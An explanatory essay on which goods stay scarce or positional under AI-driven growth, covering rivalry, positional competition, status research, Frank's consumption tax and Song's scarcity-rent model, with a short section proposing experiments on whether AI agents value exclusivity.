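# Which resources stay rivalrous or positional when AI drives economic growth

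## Rival, scarce, positional and constant-sum: four different properties

Economic growth gives people more goods and services, but not more of everything. Suppose that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots raise an economy's output tenfold, and two families' incomes rise tenfold with it. Both families can have better food, better medical care and a larger house, but if they want the same house on the same beach, one of them will go without it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on wealth after automation, Trammell thinks the very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach while taking no interest in the million or so single-family homes around Kansas City.

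People would ordinarily call the beach house "scarce", but that word covers four different properties. Only one family can live there at a time, and nobody can build a second house on the same site. Part of its appeal may be that other people have nothing as good. If one family gets the house, the other goes without. Each of these properties can occur without the others, and growth affects them differently.

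### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one party's use makes it unavailable to others. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) is the source of the definition in growth theory, and its main example of a non-rival good is the design for a new product. In Romer's illustration, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a computer disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, because factories and workers' time are rival. Both factories can use the same design, so the firm doesn't need to repeat the engineering work.

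Human skill is rival, even though it is close to information. Romer argues that a person who knows how to add cannot be in two places at once, and that training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. With AI, a skill is no longer tied to a single body. A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, are non-rival because a second data centre can run a copy without taking anything from the first. Time on the chips that run the copy is rival, so hardware limits how much AI work gets done.

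Excludability is a separate property. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, which depends on law as well as technology. Software is non-rival, yet a company can exclude people from it through copyright or encryption. A company that keeps its model's weights secret therefore makes access to them scarce by choice, whereas the beach house would stay scarce whatever its owner decided. Romer's example of a good that is rival but not excludable in practice is a parking space at a shopping centre. Two cars cannot occupy it at once, but anyone can take it because guarding it would cost more than it is worth.

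### Fixed and reproducible supply

A sandwich and a beach house are equally rival, since one person's use of either prevents someone else's. But people seldom quarrel over a sandwich, because someone can make another. A resource is reproducible if investment can expand its supply, given time, and fixed if its total supply does not respond to its price. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) uses this contrast to model an economy with one rival good that automation makes ever cheaper to produce and one good, such as a privileged location, whose quantity never changes.

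Real goods range between these two extremes. In the nineteenth century, Mill's *The Principles of Political Economy* placed ancient sculptures, pictures by old masters, building ground in a walled town and houses "peculiarly favoured by natural beauty" at the fixed end. David Ricardo had said much the same in 1817 of rare statues and wines from particular vineyards, whose supply no amount of labour can increase. Mill placed cotton cloth at the other end, since more workers and machinery would produce as much of it as anyone wanted. Farm produce came in between, because farmers can grow more, but each addition costs more than the last as they turn to worse land or more expensive methods.

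How a good is classified also depends on how long people can wait. Mill observed that the supply of corn is practically fixed until the next harvest. He also borrowed a story from the essayist Thomas De Quincey about a traveller on a Lake Superior steamboat, bound for country with no shops, who pays sixty guineas for a musical snuff-box that would have cost six in London. Craftsmen could make any number of snuff-boxes, but only one was available on the boat before sunset. Owners sometimes create shortages on purpose. In good seasons, the Dutch East India Company destroyed part of the spice crop to keep the price up.

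The owner of a resource in limited supply earns a scarcity rent, meaning income beyond what would keep the resource in use. In Mill's example, the farmers of a village grow 100 quarters of wheat (a quarter is an old measure of grain) at a cost of 20 shillings each, ordinary profit included. The population grows, and additional wheat has to come from poorer land, where it costs 25 shillings a quarter. Since all wheat of the same quality sells at one price, the first 100 quarters now sell for 25 shillings each too. That is 5 shillings a quarter more than the farmers need to keep growing them, or 500 shillings in all. If the farmers are tenants, their landlord can collect this surplus as rent.

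The poorer land limits this gain, because buyers will not pay more than it costs to bring that land into use. Mill thought sites of remarkable beauty were different. When there is no next-best site to bring into use, only buyers' willingness to pay limits the price. A richer economy can hold down the rent of a wheat field by farming better elsewhere, but it cannot do the same for the beach.

### Value that depends on rank

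A good is positional if its value to its holder depends on having more or better than others. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term. Frank (2004), in *Are Positional Externalities Different from Other Externalities?*, gives the example of a suit, which is nice if it compares well with the suits other people nearby are wearing.

Being positional and being fixed in supply are different properties, though writers often treat them as the same. Frank has described positional goods as things in fixed supply by their nature, and a Cato Institute critique objects that his own examples, which include houses and cars, seem to contradict the definition. The objection is sound. Tailors can make as many fine suits as people order, but they cannot make every suit finer than most of the others. Farmland is fixed in supply but not positional, at least to someone who wants it for wheat, because the yield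 of a field does not depend on how much land the neighbours own.

How much growth can help depends on how closely a good's value is tied to rank. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, distinguishes two kinds of positional good. A university degree, as a way to get a job, is "position-sensitive". It loses value when other applicants have better degrees, but only because of how employers happen to hire. An economy that creates more good jobs can make even the less qualified better off. First place in a race is "position-defined", because it consists in finishing ahead of everyone else. The organisers could give a gold medal to every runner who beats a certain time, but the medal would no longer show who was fastest, which is why most competitors wanted it.

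This distinction settles part of a dispute among philosophers. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argued that we cannot rely on growth to help those who have least when goods are positional. Christopher Freiman's *Priority and Position* quotes this claim but disputes the conclusion that such goods give us a robust reason to take from the better off even when nobody else receives what they lose. Brighouse and Swift are right about first places, but whether they are right about degrees depends on how growth affects the supply of jobs.

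### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Rivalry and supply are properties of a good, while positional value also depends on the people who want the good. "Constant-sum" describes a whole situation in which the parties' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one party gains only what others lose. In a race between two runners where winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, the payoffs add up to 1 whoever wins. A situation is positive-sum if some available outcome would leave every party better off than it is now.

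Even when there is only one of something, one person's gain need not be another's loss, because both sides can gain from trading it. Suppose Ana's family owns the beach house and would sell it for anything above $2 million, while Ben's family would pay up to $3 million. If Ana's family sells for $2.4 million, it gains $400,000 by its own valuation and Ben's gains $600,000. The total gain of $1 million comes from moving the same house to people who value it more.

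The two families are still in a constant-sum contest over the price, because it only determines how they split a fixed gain of $1 million. At $2.9 million, Ana's family would gain $900,000 and Ben's $100,000, and at $2.1 million the shares would reverse. De Quincey's seller on Lake Superior kept almost all of the gain by charging sixty guineas, the full amount that the snuff-box was worth to the traveller. The traveller still preferred that deal to having no box.

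Trade over a fixed resource does not always help. If both families value the house at $2.5 million, no sale can leave both better off. Valuations also depend on wealth, so a third family might love the house more than either and have only $300,000 to offer. If growth raises the first two families' valuations tenfold, from $2 million and $3 million to $20 million and $30 million, the gain from trade rises to $10 million. But there is still only one house, and the third family is further from affording it unless its own means have grown as fast.

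Even when people trade rank, both sides can sometimes gain. *Positional competition* (2014), a University of Delaware thesis, studied the market in that state's low-number licence plates, which car owners can sell to one another. A low-number plate has no practical advantage over an ordinary one, and the numbers are strictly ordered. A sale can still benefit both sides if the buyer values the number more than the seller does, though it doesn't move the owners of higher numbers up the order. First place in a race is harder to trade in this way, because paying a faster runner to lose doesn't give the buyer what first place is meant to show, which is being the fastest.

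Whether a contest is constant-sum depends on both what the parties want and what they can offer each other. Ana and Ben's situation would become constant-sum if each family cared only about having the house instead of the other family, and if nothing either could offer, including money, would make up for losing it.

### Growth when machines can replace workers

For most of economic history, machines have made workers more useful without replacing them altogether. In Trammell's example, a third hammer adds little when people have only two hands. In a standard textbook formula, output is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is the stock of machines and other capital and L is the amount of labour. Doubling the machines with the same workforce raises output by only about 26 per cent. AI-driven growth means growth in which capital comes to substitute for labour. If machines can do the workers' part too,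 doubling the machines can double output, and the extra output can pay for still more machines.

How close an economy gets to this depends on how much of the work machines can do. Under partial automation, people remain essential for some tasks, so a shortage of people still limits output. Under full automation, machines can do all the work that further growth requires. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, represent the degree of automation as the share of tasks, from 0 to 1, that "artificial labour" performs. Artificial labour does work as people do, but investors can own and accumulate it like capital.

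Full automation in this sense could still leave people with work to do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and food, from work that can stay at a fixed amount while the economy keeps growing, perhaps including crafts and hospitality. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, Restrepo's formula for output adds human labour to computing power, rather than multiplying the two as it might have before, and in the long run output grows at the same rate as computing power. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can in effect make more machines, would raise the growth rate dramatically.

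In simulations by the research organisation RAND, annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average when AI could replace people entirely than when it could only assist them. RAND treats the full-replacement scenario as an upper bound because it assumes that developers have made such systems safe. Partial automation could last. According to *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), firms often minimise their costs by automating a task only partly, because the last improvements in accuracy cost more than the labour they save. This is weaker evidence about the long run than about the next few years, because that balance will shift as AI gets cheaper and better.

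Whether human labor is still a bottleneck determines what is scarce for the two families besides the beach. While people remain a bottleneck, everyone competes for their time, and wages can rise with demand for it. Once machines can do the work, production is limited by the inputs that machines need but cannot make.

### What to ask of each resource

Whether growth eases competition for a resource depends first on whether its supply can expand, and how fast. If a new factory will end a shortage in three years, people can still fight over the existing supply or pay high prices for it until then.

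Scarcity also depends on whether people's wants run out. Satiation is the point at which having more of a good does little or nothing to satisfy its holder's wants. John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), thought that growth would bring people to that point for the needs they feel regardless of what their neighbours have. He was less hopeful about the desire for superiority, which "may indeed be insatiable", because the standard to beat rises with everyone's income. A house on another beach with an equally good view would satisfy a family that wants a beach house for the sea, but it might do nothing for a family that wants its friends' envy.

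It also matters whether people can trade their claims and rely on them afterwards. Song compares selling a fixed good on a market with rationing it by points that nobody may transfer. Equal points can give everyone equal access, but they rule out bargains like the one between Ana and Ben. A market allows such bargains but gives more weight to people who inherited more. Either arrangement needs someone to enforce it. If Ana's family could take Ben's $2.4 million and then move back into the house, Ben would not pay, and neither of them would get any of the $1 million gain.

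## Positional goods and competition for status

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Fred Hirsch asked why people in rich countries still wanted growth when its results so often disappointed them. Part of his answer was that growth can expand only part of the economy. The material economy produces goods such as food, clothes and machines, and an hour of work can yield more and more of them without loss of quality. The positional economy covers whatever is "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense", or gets worse as more people use it.

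Hirsch never defined a positional good exactly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, infers from Hirsch's examples that it is a good whose supply can grow little or not at all without a fall in quality, at least for some years. This definition is broader than the usual modern one, a good whose value depends on rank, because it includes old master paintings and landscapes that people may love for their own sake.

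The term "positional good" also covers crowding, which is easy to confuse with rank. A village little known to tourists gets slightly worse with each arrival, though none of the visitors wants to be ahead of the others. Drivers in a traffic jam would be happy for everyone to have a clear road, and a second road might provide one. More supply does not help with rank, because a status symbol that everybody owns no longer confers status.

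Growth raises the demand for all of these goods. Once people have enough food and warm housing, they start to want the suburban houses, leisure land and leading jobs they have seen richer people enjoy. In 1958 the economist Roy Harrod called such things "oligarchic wealth", meaning satisfactions available to a minority but never to the majority. A family can get them by becoming richer than its neighbours, so growth that makes every family richer cannot provide them to everyone.

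The outcome depends on how people get access. If access is open, people crowd in, and a suburb that families chose for its countryside loses that countryside when another suburb is built beyond it. Goods whose owners can keep people out go to the highest bidder. Leading jobs go to the best-qualified candidates, so candidates study for longer. If there are three posts and every candidate adds two years of study, the same three people get the posts two years later. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. He feared that such contests would "displace Smithian harmony by Hobbesian strife", so that people who had gained from each other's self-interest, as in Adam Smith's markets, would go back to fighting over shares.

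Hirsch probably overestimated how much of the economy works this way. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, points out that there can be only 500 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, but firms can create other good jobs and are constantly looking for people in many skilled fields. Education is partly positional. Hirsch's son Donald, looking back after 25 years in *Note Biografiche*, accepts that wider education can make a whole economy more productive, but thinks employers may use qualifications as a filter beyond the point where they reveal anything about fitness for the job.

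Economic theory does not settle whether people chase status more as they get richer. Hirsch's reasoning suggests that they should, because extra goods lose their appeal while extra status does not. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, argues that changes in prices could outweigh this effect. For instance, when everyone's rivals are richer too, a step up the ranking may cost so much that some people stop trying. By contrast, *Social Macroeconomics* (2019) models an economy in which technological advance increases status-seeking and weakens people's ties to one another, so that welfare stops keeping pace with output.

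### How a contest for rank destroys value

In a 2004 lecture, Frank defined a positional externality as the effect one person's purchase has on others by changing what they compare their own possessions with. If some job candidates wear tailored suits to interviews, the others make a worse impression without having changed anything, so they buy tailored suits too. Everyone has then paid for a suit and has the same chance of getting the job as before.

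Economists can put this into a utility function, a formula for how satisfied a person is. A simple version is

U = (1 − a) × log(c) + a × log(c / m)

where c is the person's own consumption, m is the average consumption of the people they compare themselves with, and a is the weight they put on the comparison, from 0 to 1. With logarithms to base 10, a tenfold rise in one person's consumption adds 1 to U if nobody else's changes. If everyone's consumption rises tenfold, c / m stays the same and U rises by only 1 − a. Conventional models set a at 0, so people feel the whole benefit of growth. If a were 1, growth would do nothing for anyone. At 0.6, people would keep 40 per cent of the benefit.

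People care about relative position more for some goods than for others, and Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, argues that this difference causes waste. Suppose people compare houses but not free time. A family that works on Saturdays to pay for a bigger house then gains status without losing any for having less free time. If every family does this, their houses rank the same as before, but they all have less free time. Frank compares this to an arms race, in which each country gives up domestic consumption for weapons that leave it no safer because its rival has done the same.

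A numerical example shows why the families don't stop. Suppose Ana and Ben can each spend 10 on extra display, such as a grander car. If only one spends, that person outranks the other, which moves 15 from the loser to the winner. The table lists Ana's result first.

| | Ben does not spend | Ben spends |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana does not spend** | 0, 0 | −15, +5 |
| **Ana spends** | +5, −15 | −10, −10 |

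Ana does better by spending whatever Ben does. If he holds back, she gets 5 instead of 0, and if he spends, she loses 10 instead of 15. The same is true for Ben, so both spend, and each ends up 10 worse off than if neither had. Rank is constant-sum here, because one gains the 15 that the other loses. The contest as a whole is not constant-sum, because the money spent on display is gone. Their combined payoff falls from 0 to −10 when one spends and to −20 when both do.

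Multiplying both incomes by ten does not change which of them is richer. If the grander car becomes cheap, both can buy one, and whoever wants to be ahead has to buy something else. The contest would end if rank mattered less to them, because it would make no sense to spend 10 to win a prize of 8, whatever the other did. It would also end if they could make a binding agreement to stop, which would leave both better off by 10. If the agreement were not binding, each could gain 5 by breaking it.

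### How much people care about rank

In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway gave choices of this kind to 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents could earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the $50,000. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes their finding that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and holiday time the least. In a later survey, health and safety were also among the least positional.

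Frank describes a similar contrast between housing and holidays. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. Yet most would rather have four weeks of holiday where others get six than two weeks where others get one.

Hypothetical choices are weak evidence of what people would do with real money. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* reports that the answers depend on the survey's design and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show them pursuing real income. A respondent who doubts that prices would be the same in a town where everyone else earned twice as much might also choose the $50,000 without any concern for rank.

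Erzo Luttmer studied people's actual circumstances rather than imaginary choices. He matched a survey that interviewed the same Americans twice, some years apart, with average earnings where they lived. Among people with equal incomes, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income. Frank adds that this does not seem to be because less happy people choose to live in richer places.

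Other researchers have since found different patterns. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016), which uses Gallup survey data, reports that well-being is higher where nearby incomes are higher, but lower where incomes across the wider region are higher. Status may not explain either result, since rich neighbours can help pay for local services and a rich region can be expensive to live in. *Where the streets have no name* finds no effect of area incomes after controlling for a person's own income. It also finds that people compare themselves mainly with family, friends, colleagues and others of their age, so Luttmer may have been looking at the wrong group. David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite, whose work Frank cites, found that women were 16 to 25 per cent more likely to look for a paid job if their sister's husband earned more than their own husband.

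House prices provide evidence from actual spending. Frank and two colleagues studied 181 American school districts in 2000, measuring inequality as the ratio of the 95th-percentile family's earnings to the median family's. Each one-point increase in that ratio was associated with a median house price about $38,000 higher, in a sample where the average was just under $125,000. Frank explains this as an "expenditure cascade", in which the richest build larger houses, the people just below them then raise their own standard for an acceptable house, and so on down the income scale. Families with no interest in rank have to keep up as well, because the better schools tend to be where the expensive houses are.

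Geography could explain part of the link between inequality and house prices. Frank compares Danville, Indiana, where the median house cost $130,900, with Mount Vernon, Illinois, where it cost $62,280 even though the median income was about $10,000 higher. Danville was much more unequal, but it is also within commuting distance of Indianapolis, and the study's controls (median income, the share of retired people and spending per pupil) do not account for proximity to a large city.

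### Whether growth makes people more satisfied

From the 1970s, the economist Richard Easterlin argued that economic growth does not make people happier. Within a country, rich people report being happier than poor people, but he found no significant link between a country's growth and its people's happiness. Japan became many times richer between the early 1960s and the late 1980s, but its average reported happiness hardly changed. Both observations make sense if people care only about how their income compares with other people's. In the formula above, a person whose income rises alone gets the full effect on happiness, but when everyone's income rises together, each person gets only 1 − a of that effect. Easterlin's evidence suggests that a is close to 1.

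Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010), in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*, used data from 140 countries to estimate the effect of income by comparing richer and poorer people within a country, richer and poorer countries in the same year, and the same countries as they grew. All three comparisons gave about the same result, which would put *a* close to 0. The estimate for growth over time was the least precise because few countries have long, consistent records.

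The effect follows the logarithm of income, so going from $500 to $600 a year adds as much satisfaction as going from $50,000 to $60,000. Within countries, a one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income (a little less than a tripling) was associated with a rise in life satisfaction of 0.22 to 0.28 standard deviations, depending on the survey. If that held for growth too, a tenfold rise in everyone's income would add between half and two-thirds of a standard deviation. This would be a large gain for a whole population, though it assumes the pattern continues well beyond today's incomes. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, looked for a level above which more income stops helping and concluded that "if there is a satiation point, we are yet to reach it."

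Easterlin replied that satisfaction rises and falls with booms and slumps, but that the link disappears over ten years or more. This dispute over long-run trends is hard to settle with the available records. Easterlin's side has more trouble explaining why people in rich countries are more satisfied on average than people in poor ones, which would not be the case if only rank within a country mattered. The desire for rank seems unlikely to cancel all of the benefit of growth, but the estimates for growth over time are imprecise enough that it could cancel some, which is all that Frank's argument about wasteful spending requires.

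### Wanting what others cannot have

People buy some goods, such as grand cars, to impress those who see them. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) tests for a more private motive, the pleasure of having something that somebody else wants and cannot get. In the first experiment, 118 people in groups of four, six or eight wrote down the most they would pay for a specially made T-shirt. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and everyone who had offered more bought a shirt at that price, so nobody had a reason to understate what it was worth to them. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to choose one, two or three people who could not buy. This did not change the others' chances of getting a shirt, yet the median offer was $5 in those groups and $2.50 in the rest.

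Imas writes in *What will be scarce?*, an essay on the economics of advanced AI, that willingness to pay "roughly doubled". The median did in the T-shirt experiment, but the average rose by nearly 50 per cent. In another experiment, 100 people online made offers for an art print, and their median offer rose from $4 to $6 when they knew that 40 of them, chosen at random, would not be able to buy it.

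Two further results make other explanations less likely. The researchers auctioned a T-shirt to groups drawn from 274 people. Barring some bidders at random raised the bids of those who remained, even though they had fewer rivals, but barring the people who wanted the shirt least left bids close to their usual level. In an online experiment, 446 people made offers for the art print as the number of others who might be shut out increased from one to three. Average offers rose by 68 cents from $3.67 among people who knew the others wanted the print at least as much as they did. Offers rose somewhat less among people who knew nothing about the others' wishes, and did not change significantly among those who knew the others wanted it no more than they did.

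This motive makes trade harder. In Imas and Madarász's model, owners enjoy a good for itself and also get some pleasure from every dollar by which someone else values it more than they do. Take the beach house again, worth $2 million to Ana's family and $3 million to Ben's. If each dollar of the difference gives Ana's family 50 cents' worth of pleasure, they will not sell for less than $2.5 million, and the gain from a sale falls from $1 million to $500,000. If each dollar gives them a full dollar's worth, a sale produces no gain. The researchers estimated about 90 cents from the T-shirt experiment, but they warn against relying heavily on the figure, and people may behave differently over a house.

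Sellers can profit from the desire for exclusivity by turning customers away. A seller of the art print would have made more money by excluding 40 per cent of buyers at random, provided that each print cost at least $2 to supply. At a lower cost, selling to everyone could be more profitable. So if automation makes goods like this almost free to supply, sellers have less reason to ration them. Imas still expects exclusivity to remain valuable, including in the premium for human-made goods, because a desire based on comparison with others is hard to satisfy permanently.

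The desire is common but not universal. In the online experiment, among people who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much, 51 per cent offered more as more people faced exclusion. Another 29 per cent did not change their offer, and 20 per cent offered less.

### Is status constant-sum?

In a single status ranking, one person can rise only if another falls, but people can care about different rankings. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people base their self-esteem on how they compare with others in whatever they think important. He thought the best way for a society to avoid large differences in self-esteem is to have no shared view of what is important. Suppose that Ana cares only about chess and Ben only about sailing. If Ana is the better chess player and Ben the better sailor, each can have the satisfaction of being ahead,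 and neither minds losing at the other's game. Their total satisfaction can therefore rise even though each ranking is constant-sum. A richer society with more free time could support many more chess and sailing clubs.

Nozick's own example shows how comparison with outsiders can undermine local status. In an isolated mountain village, a man who can make 15 basketball shots out of 150 is a star, because nobody else can make more than one. Then Jerry West, a great professional player, arrives. Television and the internet now let people in every village watch players like West, so the man's 15 shots no longer impress anyone. People also care what others think of their ladder. If Ana wants the respect of people who find chess trivial, winning at chess will not get it for her. Having many ladders can reduce the competition for esteem, but not the competition for things that go to whoever has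 the most money. A parent with the second-highest income may get only second choice of schools, however good they are at sailing.

Some gains from growth have little to do with status. A cure for a painful disease is worth having even if everyone else gets it, which fits the survey finding that health and safety are among the least positional goods. Frank agrees, and complains that competition for larger houses takes money away from medical research and similar goods. But even safety can become relative. In his lecture, Frank compared a 2,500-pound Honda Civic with sport utility vehicles weighing 6,000 pounds or more, and said that being hit by one of the heavy vehicles multiplies the odds of dying roughly fivefold. A family can protect itself by buying a heavier car, but this makes the road more dangerous for everyone in a lighter one.

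Esteem can also be mutual. Two friends can admire each other, and a country can treat all its citizens with respect, without anybody losing. This is a strong objection to calling all status constant-sum, though it does not apply to honours meant to single someone out. Someone who wants to be looked up to may be unhappy with equal respect, so the two kinds of status can conflict. How far growth leads to a struggle over status therefore depends on how much people want to be superior rather than respected, because not everyone can be superior.

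### Taxing the contest

Frank proposes taxing display like pollution. The lecture argued for higher income tax rates on top earners, but Frank has championed a progressive consumption tax for longer. Each family would pay tax on its income minus its savings, at rates that rise with that amount. A family that earned $500,000 and saved $200,000 would pay tax on $300,000, and spending another dollar on a grander house would cost it much more than investing that dollar.

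In Ana and Ben's contest, a charge of 6 would be enough to stop both from spending. If one spent while the other held back, the spender would get −1 instead of +5. If one matched a rival who spent, the result would be −16, which is worse than the −15 from not matching. Both would therefore stay at 0, and the government would collect nothing. In practice it would collect a good deal, because it cannot distinguish display from other spending, so the charge would apply to both, and people would keep buying some of each.

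Frank defends the charge with John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. He concedes that hurt feelings might not be reason enough, since people can learn to ignore a neighbour's mansion, but having to send a child to a worse school is harder to ignore.

The economists Andrew Kashdan and Daniel Klein objected that rich buyers of new luxuries, such as the first mobile phones, help pay for the development of goods that later become cheap enough for everyone. Frank answered that the tax would move money from consumption into investment, which also pays for research. *Cardinal Sins?* raises a harder problem. If people care only about their rank, everyone can cut back together without losing anything, because the ranking stays the same. If they also care about how far ahead they are, the best outcome for society can leave the rich worse off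 than the wasteful contest did. The rich would then have reason to oppose the tax even if they agreed with Frank about the waste.

The tax would also miss anyone who competes through wealth itself. A billionaire who wants the largest fortune rather than the largest yacht pays no tax on what he saves. His investments may do other people more good than a yacht would, but the gap between his wealth and theirs can keep growing.

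### Could AI agents want status?

An AI agent, a system that acts on its own to carry out a task, can hold a rank. Developers compare their models on public leaderboards, where only one model can be top, and a high place can bring in users and money for more chips. An agent that needed users or chips for some other goal could pursue rank to get them, but it would no longer need rank once it could get them another way.

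Frank traces people's desire for rank as an end in itself to natural selection. In famines the people with the most food were the ones who ate, and in most early societies high-ranking men took several wives, which left many low-ranking men with none. He also cites evidence that rank affects people's levels of serotonin and testosterone. AI systems have no such ancestry or body chemistry, but they learn from text by people who care about status, and developers sometimes reward them for beating other systems rather than for reaching a fixed standard. Either could produce something like a desire for rank. The surveys and experiments on status described above all studied people, so they aren't evidence either way about AI agents.

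Researchers could adapt the T-shirt experiment to test whether AI agents value a resource more when others can't have it. They could give several agents a budget to buy computing time, with enough available for all, and then bar some of them at random from buying it. An agent that offered to pay more after the exclusion, even though the exclusion didn't help with its own task, would be acting as about half of the people in the online experiment did. The researchers would still have to rule out imitation, since a language model's training data may include descriptions of such experiments and how people behave in them. A better test would hide the comparison inside ordinary work and measure whether the agent gave up some of its own results to stay ahead of the others.

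## When cheaper goods raise the price of what stays scarce

Growth can make a beach house harder to afford, even for a family that doesn't care about status. If AI makes food, clothes and medical care cheap, the family has money left over, but so does every other family that wants the house, and together they may bid up its price. If families instead use so much more of the cheaper goods that they spend as much on them as before, or more, they have no extra money to bid with.

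### Baumol's cost disease and the Jevons effect

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how progress in one industry raises prices in another, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. A simple version by the economist Nicola Borri has two industries, and workers can move freely between them. Suppose a worker can make 10 shirts in a day or teach for a day. Schools have to pay teachers the value of 10 shirts, or the teachers will leave for the factory. If better machines let a worker make 20 shirts a day, schools have to pay the value of 20. A day of teaching then costs twice as many shirts as before, even though the teachers' work hasn't changed.

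Workers can afford the higher price of teaching, because a day's pay still buys a day of teaching and now buys twice as many shirts. The higher price hurts people whose incomes have not kept up, such as a pensioner whose allowance is a fixed number of shirts. Borri and Reichlin (2017), in *The Housing Cost Disease*, apply the same reasoning to homes. When builders' productivity lags behind everyone else's, houses become more valuable, and wealth becomes more unequal because parents leave houses to their children.

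A school can hire another teacher, but nobody can make a second site for the beach house. The site's price rises because buyers have more to spend and isn't directly linked to wages, so it could rise even if machines did most of the work.

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that total coal consumption soared after James Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for each task, because people found so many more uses for steam power.

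The effect on the beach house's price depends on how much people spend on the cheaper good, not on how much of it they use. If the good's price halves and people buy 50 per cent more, their spending on it falls by a quarter. If they buy three times as much, their spending rises by half. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in purchases for each 1 per cent fall in price. When it is above one, a lower price raises total spending on the good.

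Trammell illustrates the low-elasticity case with a desert where a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs another oasis earns more. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by a larger factor than the quantity rises, and their combined income shrinks. Their customers then spend less on water and can spend the savings on goods that are still scarce.

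### An equation for the scarcity rent

Song builds a model that includes both possibilities. People begin with basic resources, which also serve as money, and some of them own part of a fixed asset such as land. They can consume basic resources directly, as "other goods", or producers can turn them into an automated good. Automation reduces the amount of basic resources that each unit of the automated good requires. Each person's satisfaction is

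U = v(x) + β × log(s) + γ × log(z)

where x is the person's quantity of the automated good, s of the fixed good and z of other goods. The numbers β and γ are the weights people put on the last two, and v can be any function in which each additional unit of the automated good is worth less than the one before.

The equation for the rent takes three steps. The first concerns a single buyer, who gets the most from a budget when the last dollar spent on each good brings the same satisfaction. With logarithms, another dollar brings β / (p × s) if it goes on the fixed good, whose price is p, and γ / z if it goes on other goods, whose price is 1. Setting the two equal gives

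p × s = (β / γ) × z

so each person spends a constant multiple of their other spending on the fixed good. Next, if everyone has the same β and γ, the equation also holds for the totals:

p × S = (β / γ) × Z

where S is the whole supply of the fixed good and Z is everyone's consumption of other goods. The last step uses the fact that basic resources have only two uses. If there are M of them and producers turn q × X into automated goods (X units at a cost of q each), people consume the rest, so Z = M − q × X. Therefore

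p × S = (β / γ) × (M − q × X)

The left side is the total scarcity rent. If M is 100 and β equals γ, the rent equals whatever is left over after automated goods.

| | Spent on automated goods | Spent on other goods | Scarcity rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before automation improves** | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| **Spending on automated goods falls** | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| **Spending on automated goods rises** | 75 | 25 | 25 |

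Each row adds up to more than 100 because paying rent doesn't use anything up. In the first row, users of the land pay its owners 40, and the owners can spend that 40 again, so total spending is 140.

The second and third rows could follow from the same invention. If automated goods become ten times cheaper, people who buy a little over three times as many will spend 20 on them, and people who buy 12.5 times as many will spend 75. Both groups have far more automated goods than before and the same amount of beach, but the first group pays twice as much for the beach and the second pays less.

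The equation also caps the rent at 100, up from 40, even if automated goods became free, because there would be no more resources to release. This cap depends on M staying fixed. AI-driven growth could also multiply the basic resources themselves, for instance if robots built more robots. A tenfold rise in everything on the right-hand side would raise the rent tenfold, however people divided their spending.

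### How quickly people get enough

Whether spending rises or falls depends on how quickly people value an extra unit of the automated good less as they get more of it. Song measures this with relative curvature. If curvature is constant at one, doubling how much a person has halves the value of one more unit. Spending and the rent then both stay the same as the price falls.

When consumption doubles at a curvature above one, the value of another unit falls by more than half. People buy more of the automated good but spend less on it in total, and part of what they save goes into bidding for land, even if they are not yet satiated. At a curvature below one, additional units stay useful for longer, so spending on the automated good grows and land rent falls. In Song's simulations of a 100,000-fold rise in productivity, the price of the fixed good rose from about 2.8 to 9.9 when curvature was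 1.8, did not change when it was 1, and fell by 3.7, almost to zero, when it was 0.6.

Artificial light is a real example of a good with a curvature very close to one. Tsao, Saunders and colleagues (2010), in *Lighting Technologies, Costs & Energy Demand*, gathered estimates of light use from three centuries and six continents. People in Britain used about 80,000 times as much light per head in 2000 as in 1700. Yet the data fit a constant share of income spent on light, about 0.72 per cent, so cheaper light freed almost no money for anything else.

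Demand for light may be slowing now, a possibility Tsao and colleagues raised. According to IEA 4E's *The Role of LED Lighting in Climate*, lighting's share of the world's electricity fell from about 19 per cent in 2000 to 12 per cent in 2025, though the amount of electricity it used rose by more than a third. This is only a hint of slowing demand, because the figures measure lighting's share of electricity rather than its share of income.

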